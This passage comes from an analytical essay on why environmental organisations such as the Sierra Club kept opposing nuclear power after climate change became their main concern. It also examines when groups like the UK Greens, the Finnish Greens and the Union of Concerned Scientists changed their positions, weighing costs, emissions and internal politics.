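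A simpler explanation for the crowding-out result is that nuclear, renewable and other power must add up to 100 per cent, so a country that gets 80 per cent from dams can't get more than 20 per cent from reactors. *An attempt of reproduction of Sovacool et al.'s "Differences in carbon emissions"* (Perez, 2022) proved that when three shares make up a whole, at least two of the three pairs must be negatively correlated. Most of the renewable power in the data also came from dams, so the results are weak evidence about whether reactors hinder wind and solar farms.

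Sovacool and his co-authors replied, in *A dialogue on examining datasets in the nuclear vs renewable energy debate* (2021), that dams are renewable and that they had claimed only a correlation. But Sovacool and Stirling, in *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research*, had advised countries to put renewables ahead of nuclear power, which makes sense only if the correlation reflects a cause. Their better defence is that nuclear power's link to low emissions, whether or not it was statistically significant, was weaker than that of renewables. But that gap disappears when seven countries are left out, so Fell and colleagues have the stronger case, and this dispute gives no good reason to doubt that reactors displaced fossil fuels.

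### Cheap solar panels as an offset

The best defence of the German movement is that it helped to make solar power cheap. The Greens who negotiated the phase-out also backed the renewable energy law of 2000. The law guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, initially about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and required grid companies to take that electricity first. Panels were so expensive that few people would have bought them otherwise. By the end of 2012 Germany had about a third of the world's 100 gigawatts of solar capacity.

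Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik estimated in 2018 that all countries' policies to expand the market together accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. They did not estimate Germany's share, but a rough calculation is possible. Panel costs have fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity. Without Germany's panels, world capacity in 2012 would have been a third lower and panels about 14 per cent more expensive. The world was then adding about 30 gigawatts a year, so Germany brought cheap solar power forward by about a year.

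Bringing solar power's steady growth forward by a year adds about one recent year's output to the cumulative total. Solar panels produced about 2,100 terawatt-hours in 2024, and generating that from fossil fuels would have emitted very roughly 1 to 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is several times the extra carbon from the German closures up to 2017. The figure could be higher, because Chinese companies built factories to supply German customers and other governments copied Germany's law, or lower, if Japan, Spain or China would have stepped in sooner without Germany.

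But the offset helps the case for opposing reactors only if the law depended on that opposition. Emblemsvåg cites research that traces Germany's energy transition to the anti-nuclear movement of the late 1970s, and the Greens would hardly have been in government when the law passed in 2000 without that movement. The movement therefore deserves some credit for the solar panels, but the reactor closures of 2011 cannot have caused the law. A centre-right government that supported nuclear power had already passed a weaker law in 1990 that guaranteed a market for renewable power, and Merkel's government kept the guaranteed prices in 2010 when it extended the lives of the reactors. Germany could therefore have had both cheap solar power and working reactors.

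### New reactors in 2026

Opposing a new reactor today need not lead to more coal, because a utility can build a solar farm instead, which it could not do in the 1970s. Pistner and colleagues calculate that replacing coal power with power from new European reactors costs €102 to €158 per tonne of emissions avoided. If reactor power costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than coal power and avoids 900 grams of emissions, for example, the cost is about €111 a tonne. They find that wind and solar often cost less than coal and so save money as well as carbon. They expect power from conventional reactors to cost 26 to 36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, compared with 2 to 6 cents for onshore wind.

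Reactors are also slow to build. Pistner and colleagues estimate that construction takes eight years or more, compared with less than five for onshore wind and large solar farms. The nuclear industry reports a similar figure, a median of about seven and a half years for reactors that joined the grid in 2022. If wind farms could replace a large coal plant in four years and a reactor would take ten, choosing the reactor would mean burning coal for six more years and emitting another 35 to 52 million tonnes.

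Supporters of nuclear power object that these comparisons ignore reliability. IAI's *The maths on renewable energy isn't adding up* likens wind and solar power to an internet connection that works only in good weather, and argues that Germany would have saved money and cut emissions with nuclear power. A better comparison would include the cost of the whole system, including storage, power lines and backup. Pistner and colleagues reply that reactors are poor backup. Construction and financing make up 80 to 85 per cent of the cost, so if a reactor ran half as much, each unit of its power would cost nearly twice as much.

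In five global climate models, nuclear power supplies between 0 and 9 per cent of electricity in 2050. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. To do that, they would have to add more capacity each year, on average, than the world added in 1985, the record year.

Critics can argue that Western reactors are expensive partly because opposition helped to stop companies building them regularly. At Barakah, the cost fell by more than half between the first and fourth reactors. If the critics are right, past campaigns did more damage than today's prices suggest, but a government choosing a power station now still has to pay those prices. In Europe and North America, opposing a new reactor probably does little harm to the climate as long as the money goes to wind and solar instead. This argument doesn't apply to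 China, where recent reactors have cost about a third as much per kilowatt as American ones.

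## Why did the position persist once climate change became the main concern?

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Michael Brune, then executive director of the Sierra Club, said that closing coal plants was the most important thing the club could do for public health. He also wanted to close reactors, but "more slowly", he said in *What's next for nuclear power* (Whitford, 2011). Despite putting coal first, the club kept opposing nuclear power, and its board formally renewed that position in 2024.

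One explanation is lock-in, in which a position survives through habit, identity or organisational rules after the reasons for it have weakened. The other is that the club's leaders know reactors emit little carbon but sincerely believe that waste, weapons, accidents and cost matter more. That can explain most of what the club has done about new reactors, but its treatment of working reactors looks more like lock-in.

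### Illinois and the 2017 memo

In June 2016 Exelon, the largest owner of American reactors, said it would close two plants in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the Sierra Club was debating whether to stop seeking the early closure of existing reactors (quoted in Dawid, 2016, *Shuttering of Illinois Nuke Plants Cause Enviro Groups to Rethink Opposition*). The newspaper also reported that the club was in talks over a deal to keep the Illinois plants open, according to a passage reproduced in NRDC's *Illinois Energy and a Note on Nukes*. Brune wrote to the paper to deny that the club had softened its position. In *The Sierra Club Still Opposes Nuclear Power* (Brune, 2016), he called nuclear power "a bridge to nowhere" and said the club was in the Illinois coalition to promote renewables and efficiency, not to preserve reactors.

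Six months later the club's Illinois chapter backed a bill that gave the two plants $2.4 billion over ten years, as Irfan (2016) reported in *Under Trump, some enviros softening to nuclear, gas, CCS*. The chapter had opposed earlier versions. The bill also strengthened the state's support for renewables and efficiency.

In July 2017 the two leaders of the club's energy programme sent every chapter a set of rules for such deals. Mann and Simons (2017), in *Clarifying Sierra Club policy and protocols related to nuclear subsidies and bailouts*, made opposition the default for any subsidy or life extension. They began by saying that renewables and efficiency were increasingly ready to replace reactors without natural gas. Further down, they explained that the club needed a procedure because of places where "increased coal and gas will be used to replace the lost generating capacity". The procedure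 has four steps:

1. A chapter that wants to support a deal, or merely not oppose it, writes a memo covering uranium mining, routine radioactive emissions, waste, catastrophic accidents and environmental justice, among other things.
2. The leaders of Beyond Coal, the club's campaign against coal plants, and the Nuclear Free Team, its anti-nuclear campaigners, each recommend a position.
3. Mann and Simons decide, unless the board wants to.
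4. If they allow the exception, the club must say "early and often" that it opposes nuclear power and did everything it could to avoid the deal.

This is the best evidence for one proposed mechanism of lock-in, that specialist committees gain a say over exceptions to the policy they exist to defend. The Nuclear Free Team has no veto, however, and Beyond Coal has good reason to care about what replaces a reactor. The burden of proof is still uneven, because a chapter that wants to accept a subsidy has to document the harms of nuclear power, while one that wants to fight a subsidy doesn't have to estimate the coal or gas that power companies would burn if it won.

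The club's energy policy also allows an exception only if the deal strongly favours efficiency, renewables and lower emissions, and its "environmental impacts are insubstantial". Mann and Simons had called nuclear power "dirty energy" in their first sentence. Read literally, the second condition would rule out every deal involving a reactor.

A national club has good reason to set a strict default. If it let every state chapter decide alone, Exelon could negotiate with them one at a time, offering each some money for wind and solar in return for its support, and the club would soon have no national policy. But a rule that guarded against this could just as easily have required an estimate of the carbon at stake.

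The club made another exception in 2021, when it backed an Illinois law that subsidised more of Exelon's reactors and required coal and gas plants to stop emitting carbon by 2045. Its Illinois director said in Sierra Club's *After Years of Grassroots Efforts, Illinois Passes Nation-Leading Climate & Equity Bill* (2021) that the club "unequivocally opposes nuclear energy", though the law included "difficult compromises". He counted Exelon's reactors among the "dirty energy" that Illinois would eventually replace. His statement was almost exactly the disclaimer that the 2017 rules required. The club had compromised in practice, but members who read the announcement would have learned only that it opposed nuclear power as much as before.

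### The votes of 2023 and 2024

Volunteers made the next push. According to the Sierra Club's *Club Documents*, the Iowa chapter proposed a resolution to "ramp up" the club's opposition. The Council of Club Leaders, which represents the chapters, adopted it in September 2023 by 30 votes to 8, with 6 abstentions. The council called nuclear power "a false climate solution". It asked the board to have staff work against reactors as part of the club's climate campaign, to plan for a future without new reactors, including small factory-built ones, and to replace existing reactors "urgently".

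The board gave the council less than it had asked for. On 18 May 2024 it readopted the 1974 policy, which covers only new reactors, and left the 1979 call for closures in place but did not renew it. The Sierra Club committee that drafted the board's resolution argued that nobody had dealt with the problems of safety, waste and weapons, and that reactors took money from wind and solar power. Neither the council nor the committee gave an estimate of how closing reactors would affect emissions, although Indian Point had closed only two years before the council met. The council's vote shows that opposition was strong among active volunteers, though nearly a third of the delegates did not support the resolution. The result is weak evidence of what ordinary members thought, because they had no vote.

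### Founding stories, members and allies

On 30 September 2026 about three dozen protesters stood outside a conference on new reactors in Lowell, Massachusetts. *Clamshell Alliance returns to the barricades* (Detmold, 2026) reports that many of them had first come together in the mid-1970s to stop the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. For people whose friendships and proudest memories come from fighting a reactor, changing their minds would mean deciding that they had spent decades on a mistake. The German Greens also trace their origins to the fight against nuclear power. The Sierra Club doesn't, because it began as a group devoted to mountains and once recommended reactors as an alternative to dams. Loyalty to a founding cause might explain why the club's Nuclear Free Team still opposes nuclear power, but not why the whole club does.

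Fear of losing members could keep the club from changing its position, even if most members would accept a change. Suppose 10 per cent of members would leave if the club dropped its opposition to reactors, while 50 per cent mildly prefer to drop it but would stay either way. If the club dropped it, it would lose a tenth of its members and gain almost nobody. If members left because they disagreed with the club's position, the next survey of members would also show more support for that position.

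Nobody seems to have measured how many Sierra Club members would leave over nuclear power. The club had other reasons to fear losing people. *Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* (Fahrenthold and Brown, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the club had lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, and was trying to close a projected $40 million deficit. But it lost them while its nuclear policy stayed the same. Its leaders also do not always avoid controversy to keep members. *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the club's head refused to retreat from its commitments on social justice.

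Allies have pushed the Sierra Club both toward and away from accepting nuclear power. The Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition (2025), to which the club belonged in 2021, applauded a large energy law in October 2025 that also ended the state's ban on new large reactors. In Sierra Club's *Moratorium on New Nuclear Remains in Place in Illinois* (2023), the club's Illinois director had praised the governor for vetoing an attempt to lift that ban. Anti-nuclear groups have pushed the club to stay opposed. When the Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that the club's position was softening, the editor of an anti-nuclear newsletter called the report "agitprop" in *Manufacturing dissent* (Green).

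The evidence on donors is weaker. The club continued to oppose reactors after $25 million in donations from an energy company ended in 2010, so that money can't be why the position persisted.

### Judging evidence by what the group believes

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied what he called identity-protective cognition, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one's group believes and find fault with evidence that threatens it. This can be sensible for an ordinary person, whose opinion about reactors has almost no effect on the climate but who may lose friends by disagreeing with the group. The opinions of a large environmental group's leaders do affect policy, but these leaders also have more to lose socially by changing their minds.

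Opponents of nuclear power are not alone in reasoning like this. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, tested the idea on 1,800 people as an explanation for why white men worry less than others about many risks. By the group's account, the pattern came from a minority with strongly hierarchical and individualist views, less than a sixth of the population. These people seemed to play down dangers that would reflect badly on activities they valued.

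Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of nuclear power from 0 to 10, answer eight questions on basic science and solve 14 mathematical problems. The gap between cultural groups' risk ratings was larger among people who scored well, the opposite of what we would expect if people disagreed about reactors because some of them lacked knowledge. The table gives the average ratings implied by the regression results for people one standard deviation above or below average on each scale.

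| Rated risk of nuclear power (0–10) | Low science and maths scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians who favour collective action | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Individualists who favour social hierarchy | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 2.6 |

High scorers in both groups were less worried about reactors than low scorers were. The gap between the groups, which critics of the environmental movement often cite, grew as scores rose because worry fell further among the individualists. Cultural outlook also mattered much less for nuclear power than for climate change. Adding it to the test scores raised the share of variation explained from 9 to 15 per cent for nuclear power, and from 1 to about 30 per cent for climate change.

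Identity therefore has a modest influence on opinions about reactors, at least in this survey. The gap could also arise because egalitarians trust companies and regulators less, as someone who remembered the faults at Bodega Bay and Diablo Canyon would have had reason to. A survey taken at one time can't separate biased reading of the evidence from honest differences in trust.

*Nuclear Cognition*, a review by De Kirby and Nordhaus for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, traces how reactors became a cultural issue. It reports that majorities of 70 to 80 per cent favoured nuclear power until about 1977, and draws on research by the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, who found that opposition began with dissenting experts, then spread to the press, then to Congress and the courts, and finally to the public. For some dissenters, the real issue was who should hold power. The writer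 Jerry Mander argued in 1978 that anyone who accepted reactors also accepted "a technoscientific-industrial-military elite".

People with egalitarian politics thus came to be expected to oppose nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus think people also began to see energy sources as either small, clean and natural, like a rooftop solar panel, or large, dirty and industrial, like a coal plant, and to put reactors in the second group. In one American survey they cite, 56 per cent of respondents thought nuclear power was at least a moderate cause of climate change. Many members of environmental groups may therefore see no conflict between opposing reactors and wanting to cut carbon emissions.

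Some campaigners still present nuclear power as a choice between political sides. Grossman and Wasserman (July 2026) told readers in *Nuclear Power is Now Trump Power…What Could Go Wrong?* that anyone advocating nuclear power in any form was promoting a Trump swindle. An environmentalist who reads that will find it harder to say that a particular reactor should stay open.

This history only partly fits the Sierra Club. Its board turned against new reactors in 1974, after revelations about cooling systems and earthquake faults and before public opinion divided. The club helped create the cultural divide, so identity better explains why the position lasted than why the board adopted it.

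### From safety to cost and speed

In 1979 the Sierra Club's directors objected to reactors because people make mistakes. By April 2017 the club's Nuclear Free Campaign was giving members a fact sheet with mostly different reasons. The campaign argued that reactors cost too much, took 10 to 15 years to build, could not adjust to changes in wind and solar output, and had "a big carbon footprint" once mining and construction were included.

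More recently, climate change itself has become a reason to oppose reactor licences. In *Climate change matters*, Curran (2026), a lawyer for the Sierra Club and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, argues that regulators must consider how worsening floods, storms and heat could affect a plant over decades of operation. A federal appeals court rejected the two groups' case in July 2026 and upheld the regulator's use of a general environmental analysis for licence renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

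A critic would say that the club reached its conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards. The best evidence is that in 2017 it made opposition to working plants the default. Cost and speed are objections to building reactors, not to running them, so if these had become the club's main reasons, it should have grown more tolerant of working plants.

The Illinois subsidy shows how much less it can cost to avoid emissions by keeping existing plants open than by building new ones. The two plants, with a combined capacity of about 2.9 gigawatts, produce some 23 terawatt-hours a year, so the subsidy of $240 million a year comes to about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. If gas would otherwise have replaced all that power, the state paid roughly $20 to $26 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. If wind would have replaced half of it, the state paid about twice as much. Both figures are far below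 the €102 to €158 a tonne that Pistner and colleagues calculate for replacing coal with new European reactors.

The fact sheet also has a mistaken heading, "Six times as much carbon can be saved with efficiency or wind", which is based on an estimate that nuclear power emits six times as much as onshore wind. Suppose wind emits 10 grams per kilowatt-hour and nuclear power 60, and each replaces a gas plant that emits 450. Wind then saves 440 grams and nuclear power 390, so wind saves only about 13 per cent more. People looking for reasons to support a conclusion are less likely to check a number that helps them.

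The charitable reading is that the club was responding to a change in the facts. Wind and solar power have become cheap, and it would be strange for an opponent of nuclear power to ignore that.

The policy the Sierra Club readopted in 2024 still cites its old concerns about safety, waste and weapons. Its concern about cost was not entirely new. In 1972 the club's directors wanted nuclear companies to bear the full cost of accidents, and in 1986 the club gave high cost as one reason not to pursue fusion reactors, which would join atoms instead of splitting them.

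The charitable reading is better for new reactors. Cost and speed are good objections to building them, and people with no anti-nuclear past raise them too. The club's Nuclear Free Team even links to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on its page *Not a Climate Solution*. But the critic has the stronger case on working reactors, because the club's newer reasons mostly don't apply to them and its conclusion barely changed.

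### The case for a sincere judgement

A group can accept that reactors emit almost no carbon and still want them closed, most plainly because of their waste. Kraft, who directs a local anti-nuclear group, writes in *The Energy Bill Trojan Horse* that Illinois alone has more than 11,000 tons of highly radioactive waste and no prospect of a permanent federal site before 2050. The state originally banned new reactors until somebody solved this problem, and nobody has. It is hardly irrational to keep opposing reactors when the condition for accepting them has not been met.

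Fukushima also happened after climate change had become a leading concern. It showed that a rich country with long experience of reactors could lose control of three of them at once. Anyone who had doubted the club's 1979 view of human error had a new reason to reconsider. Climate change also does not weaken the link between civilian reactors and weapons.

The club can also point to its record on carbon. Brune said in 2011 that the number of proposed coal plants defeated in the country had just reached 150. Preventing a coal plant that would have run saves about as much carbon as keeping open a reactor of the same output that coal would have replaced. Cheap gas and weak demand would have stopped some of those plants anyway, as they stopped many reactors. Still, an organisation indifferent to carbon would not have fought so many coal plants. The club's leaders may reasonably believe that renewables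 can replace both coal and nuclear power if they keep pressing for it.

These reasons are much weaker when a reactor is already running. The club's figure is 2,000 tonnes of high-level waste a year from about 100 American reactors, so closing one of them 20 years early avoids about 400 tonnes. Somebody still has to guard the tens of thousands of tonnes that already exist. Closing a reactor in Illinois also does little to stop the spread of weapons to other countries.

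A sincere case for closing nuclear plants early therefore rests mainly on the risk of accidents. Jarvis and colleagues found that in Germany this risk would have to be enormous to justify the deaths from the coal power that replaced nuclear. In a state where gas or wind would replace it, fewer people would die, and someone who feared meltdowns could defend closure more easily.

### Telling lock-in from sincere judgement

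Both explanations predict that the club will go on opposing reactors, so its opposition can't show which is right. Other observations can.

| Observation | What sincere judgement would predict | The Sierra Club |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for changing the policy | The group names them and reviews the policy when one is met | Named for new reactors; none for working ones since 1979 |
| New and working reactors | Weaker opposition to working ones, which are already built | Slower closure in 2011, but default opposition to both in 2017 |
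| Exceptions when much carbon is at stake | Some | Illinois in 2016 and 2021 |
| What would replace a closed reactor | Leaders ask for an estimate before deciding | Not explicitly required in 2017; missing from the 2023 and 2024 resolutions |
| Similar groups without an anti-nuclear past | Most reach the same conclusion | Several did not |

The exceptions count against the strongest version of lock-in, since a club that could not respond to evidence would have fought both Illinois laws. The missing estimates are the strongest evidence for lock-in. Weighing a reactor's risks against its climate benefit requires knowing how large the benefit is, but the club's rules require detail only about the risks. The club's leaders had been alerted to this question, because two scientists on the board warned of more damage from coal in an early vote on the policy, according to the American Nuclear Society.

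Groups with the same facts about climate change took different positions on nuclear power. In 2016 the World Wildlife Fund, the National Audubon Society and the Nature Conservancy told Irfan that they were neutral, while Greenpeace, which had long opposed nuclear power, remained opposed. The Clean Air Task Force, a climate group without that history, welcomed the end of the Illinois ban in *Illinois fully lifts decades-long nuclear moratorium* (2025). This pattern suggests that a group's past influences its judgement. But organisations with different pasts also have different values, and a group more concerned about radioactive waste would have been more likely to oppose reactors in both 1975 and 2025.

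The 2017 protocol was still on the club's list of *Nuclear Policies* in 2026, so the next proposal to close a working reactor will be a better test. If the club publishes an estimate of how much coal and gas would replace the reactor, and still prefers closure, its critics will have to dispute its values. If it opposes the reactor without considering what would replace it, they can fairly say that the club based its decision on its rules.

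## When have environmental organisations changed their minds?

Environmental organisations that are locked into opposing nuclear power can still change their position. Members of the Green Party of England and Wales voted at their Brighton conference in early October 2026 to drop the party's commitment to phase out nuclear power. The journalist Chris Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anti-Zionist and pro-nuclear* that earlier attempts to change the policy had failed repeatedly, often by huge margins. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group, had moved in the same direction in 2018, and the Finnish Greens in 2022.

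### What the Greens voted for

The Green Party's old energy policy promised that "nuclear power, coal and incineration of waste will be phased out". The new version names only fossil fuels as an example of what the party would phase out. *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy* (2026), from the industry news service World Nuclear News, gives both texts. The party still wants most electricity to come from wind and rooftop solar panels. Nuclear fission now appears on a second list of low-carbon sources, along with dams, tidal power and solar farms.

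Chris Jarvis (2026) reported in *Green Party abandons opposition to nuclear power* that Green Party members also rewrote a sentence saying that the nuclear industry "can never be sustainable and must be phased out" so that it now refers to fossil fuels. They deleted a promise to ban all shipments of nuclear fuel immediately. Taken literally, that ban would have closed each reactor the next time it needed refuelling.

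Neither outlet gave a vote count. Motions passed at the conference become formal party policy, but not always manifesto pledges, as Chris Jarvis explained before the vote in *Will Green Party members vote to call Zionism racism?* (2026).

Carla Denyer, the party's energy spokesperson and a former renewable energy engineer, told World Nuclear News that the change "does not commit the party to backing new nuclear". She said that as energy secretary she would keep existing plants running and look very carefully at the cost, speed and environmental effects of any new one. Her reason for keeping the old plants was that much of a plant's carbon footprint comes from building it. The emissions from whatever replaced them matter much more. British reactors generate roughly 35 to 40 terawatt-hours a year, and on the UNECE figures, generating that from gas would add about 14 to 20 million tonnes of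 emissions annually. The vote alone doesn't prevent those emissions, because the party has only five members of Parliament and can't decide whether reactors stay open.

### The campaign inside the party

The winning motion came from party members who had launched a website in November 2025. In Greens For Nuclear's *Emergency Blogpost For Welsh Emergency Motion* (2026), they describe the motion as a way to judge energy proposals case by case. They did not ask the party to become pro-nuclear. According to a critical commentary republished as nuclear-news' *UK's Green Party goes nuclear* (2026), their briefing paper presented the motion as a commitment to follow current science.

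The paper cited Our World in Data's low death rates for nuclear power. It also argued that reprocessing spent fuel would cut the time it stays more radioactive than uranium ore from about 300,000 years to 9,000. The campaigners conceded that wind and solar power were cheaper, but thought this hardly mattered, because the British market pays every generator the price of the most expensive one running. That is a poor argument for new plants, since most new British wind farms and reactors earn a guaranteed price or revenue, so customers do pay more for the expensive ones.

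Greens for Nuclear Energy, an older group with almost the same name, had been making a similar case for years. In its *No compromise to combat climate change*, the councillor Dave Plummer admits that opposing nuclear power was one of several beliefs he had "accepted as true without really looking into them". Another supporter, in the group's *What people say*, calls the traditional Green stance "deeply mistaken and self-defeating". Plummer's account is useful first-hand evidence of lock-in, though people who have changed sides may exaggerate how little they had thought about their old view.

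### Did new members swing the vote?

The party had 115,000 members in October 2025, according to the Morning Star, and more than 200,000 a year later, so at least two fifths of the later members had joined within the year. The political scientist James Dennison argues in *From Protest to Pluralist?* that the party grew by adding people who cared about austerity, Brexit and Gaza to its environmental core. These people may have been less attached to an anti-nuclear policy that long-standing members had defended for decades.

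Newcomers could have decided a close vote, but probably not a lopsided one. Suppose they cast 40 per cent of the votes. If longer-standing members opposed the motion by 60 to 40, it would have needed support from about 65 per cent of newcomers to pass. If they opposed it by 80 to 20, it would have needed 95 per cent, which is hard to believe. Given how heavily the party had rejected similar motions before, some older members had probably changed their minds too. Only members who attended the conference could vote, and newcomers may be less likely to travel to it.

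Age may have mattered more than when members joined. The Young Greens, the party's youth wing, voted to support nuclear power about three years earlier, before the surge in membership. The 24-year-old who wrote Greens For Nuclear's post claims to be one of the group's oldest members, and says the people who speak against nuclear power "all seem to be retirees". That is one campaigner's impression, but it is what we would expect if the old position depended partly on memories of the protests of the 1970s and 1980s.

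### The open letter and the COP31 statement

Within three weeks of the vote, 39 campaigners and academics had signed an open letter telling the party that it had "taken a wrong turn on nuclear". They included Mike Childs, head of science, policy and research at Friends of the Earth, Doug Parr, Greenpeace UK's chief scientist, and Jonathon Porritt, a former co-chair of the party. nuclear-news' *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn* (2026) reproduces a newspaper report of their arguments. The signatories wrote that reactors take so long to plan and build that choosing them means burning fossil fuels for longer. They also argued that the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf had shown how vulnerable nuclear plants are to attack, and that climate change would endanger plants on the coast and inland.

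Amory Lovins, whose "soft path" had shaped the movement's energy plans in the 1970s, repeated the argument about cost in a comment on the republished commentary. He said the same money would displace far more fossil fuel if Britain spent it on wind or solar power. Pistner and colleagues give prices that support his argument, as long as the money would go to those sources.

Like the Sierra Club's newer reasons, the arguments about delay and money count only against new reactors. A Green who accepted both could still vote for the new policy, support keeping existing plants open and oppose every new one. The risk of attack, however, applies to any reactor with fuel in it.

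In *Disastrous motion at Green Party Conference*, the energy policy writer David Toke says the Green Party has abandoned its roots in opposing nuclear weapons. He argues that Britain sets a bad example by encouraging nuclear power while disputes over weapons in Israel, Iran and Saudi Arabia are central to the conflict in the Middle East. But Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, so closing its nuclear power stations could reduce proliferation only by influencing other governments, and it is hard to know how many would follow.

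The objections soon became international. Friends of the Earth Japan's *Nuclear Power Is Not a Climate Solution; Instead, It Is a Problem!* (2026) summarises a joint statement that 100 environmental, Indigenous and public health groups and campaigners issued on 13 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The signatories asked governments to reject the pledge to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, which would mean adding 40 gigawatts a year through the 2030s and 2040s. Their other main demand was that governments end public subsidies and climate finance for nuclear energy and prioritise renewables, efficiency, storage and better grids.

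Several signatories drew on experience in their own countries. Esther Yu, of the Korean Federation for Environmental Movements, pointed out that SMART, a small South Korean reactor, won design approval in 2012 but nobody has built one. Pınar Demircan, a Turkish campaigner, warned that summer sea temperatures near the Akkuyu plant reach 32°C, and warm rivers and seas have already forced European reactors offline. Ayumi Fukakusa, of Friends of the Earth Japan, noted that Japan still has no permanent site for its most radioactive waste.

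They have a good case against the tripling pledge. But their demand about subsidies, as summarised, makes no exception for working reactors, so it would rule out even cheap subsidies like those that kept the Illinois plants open.

### Wales and the meaning of "case by case"

The Wales Green Party belongs to the larger party but organises separately. Its policy had already drawn criticism in April, when Envirotec's *Welsh Greens anti nuclear stance draws criticism amid wider energy debate* (2026) noted concerns that Wales could miss out on investment. In November, a leading activist urged the Welsh party to keep opposing nuclear projects, according to *'Keep Wales nuclear free' pleads activist in wake of Green Party policy change* (Shipton, 2026). An emergency motion to the Welsh party's annual meeting proposed campaigning against all new nuclear developments in Wales.

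The proposers claimed to be applying the new policy, not rejecting it. They argued that members had agreed to judge proposals case by case, that Wales was a single "case", and that nuclear plants there failed the test because no Green government in Wales had put the party's criteria into effect. Greens For Nuclear replied that by this reasoning the Welsh party would have to oppose every form of electricity generation until it took office. The reply is fair, because a test that no plant can meet amounts to permanent opposition, as did the growth condition in the Sierra Club's 1974 resolution.

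The campaigners' evidence on waste was weaker. They cited UNECE's estimate that, per terawatt-hour, the toxic substances released over a nuclear plant's life do less harm to human health than those from solar panels (5.3 units, against 14 for a common type of rooftop panel). But UNECE counts radiation separately, and radiation is what most opponents of nuclear waste fear.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists in 2018

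The Union of Concerned Scientists led the criticism of untested emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s. By 2018 cheap gas was making American reactors unprofitable. A third of the country's nuclear plants were either losing money or already due to shut, according to a Guardian article that Grist republished. In a report that year, the group warned that early closures could raise emissions by as much as 6 per cent.

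The article applies the 6 per cent figure to all American emissions, but the figure makes sense only for emissions from power stations. American reactors generate about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If gas replaced a third of that, annual emissions would rise by about 110 to 140 million tonnes, or 2 to 3 per cent of the national total of more than 5 billion tonnes.

Steve Clemmer, the group's director of energy research, accepted that renewables could eventually replace coal, gas and nuclear power, but he thought nobody could build them fast enough to halve the world's emissions by 2030, as was needed. He thought new reactors were enormously expensive, but saw a case for the government to spend about $814 million a year on keeping unprofitable existing reactors open. Gregory Jaczko, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected that the group's models didn't reflect the real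 market, in which renewables were becoming cheaper faster than expected. That would weaken the case for subsidies in places that were building renewables quickly. But in Ohio and Pennsylvania, where gas was plentiful and clean energy policy was weak, closures were still likely to raise emissions.

This was a smaller change than the one in Brighton. The group had never been a militant opponent of nuclear power, and Clemmer said only that it was "getting a bit more vocal" about the benefits of keeping plants open.

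### Finland and Germany in the same crisis

The Finnish Greens left coalition governments in 2002 and 2014 over decisions to allow new reactors. In May 2022 their party conference adopted a programme that described nuclear power as sustainable, supported extending the lives of existing reactors and called for easier licensing of small new ones. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and Russian electricity exports to Finland had stopped earlier in May.

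The energy crisis can't fully explain the change, because the Finnish Greens had begun softening their opposition several years earlier. A group of pro-science members called Viite had long argued for the shift. Finland was also building a permanent underground store for spent fuel, so the party could see an answer to the concern about waste that American campaigners were still raising.

The German Greens were in government during the same crisis and barely changed their position. In October 2022 their conference agreed to keep two of the last three reactors available until the following April, but refused to buy new fuel for them. The parties' origins may help to explain the difference. The German Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, whereas the Finnish party traces its origins to a 1979 campaign to save a lake rich in birdlife.

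Two large American groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund, are harder to classify. In 2016 both backed the Illinois law that subsidised two nuclear plants, and the Council also signed the agreement to close Diablo Canyon. They seem to have been bargaining over individual plants and their replacements, which is closer to the "case by case" approach than to a change of mind.

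| Organisation | Year | Old position | New position | Possible triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 2018 | Critical of reactor safety | Subsidise unprofitable plants; new ones too expensive | Closures caused by cheap gas; the 2030 climate target |
| Finnish Greens | 2022 | Against new reactors | Extend old reactors; make small new ones easier to license | Internal campaign; energy crisis; progress on waste |
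| German Greens | 2022 | Close the last reactors by December | Close them by April | Energy crisis |
| Green Party of England and Wales | 2026 | Phase out nuclear power | No phase-out; judge new plants case by case | Internal campaign; younger and newer members |

### What the cases have in common

In both parties that reversed their policy, organised groups of members campaigned for the change, and a conference then voted on it. At the Union of Concerned Scientists, the change came from researchers. The Sierra Club, which readopted its opposition to new reactors in 2024, left the decision to its board. Member votes can also keep an old position in place. Green Party members in England and Wales repeatedly rejected the same change, so these cases don't show that ordinary members are more open to nuclear power than leaders and long-serving activists are.

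An energy crisis doesn't seem to be enough to change an organisation's mind, since the Finnish Greens changed course and the German Greens didn't. Judging existing reactors separately from new ones may help more. It let Clemmer and Denyer defend working plants while still objecting to the cost of new ones. A campaigner who has spent years attacking that cost can accept this compromise without admitting to having been wrong. The compromise isn't a necessary step, though, because the Finnish Greens accepted new reactors as well.

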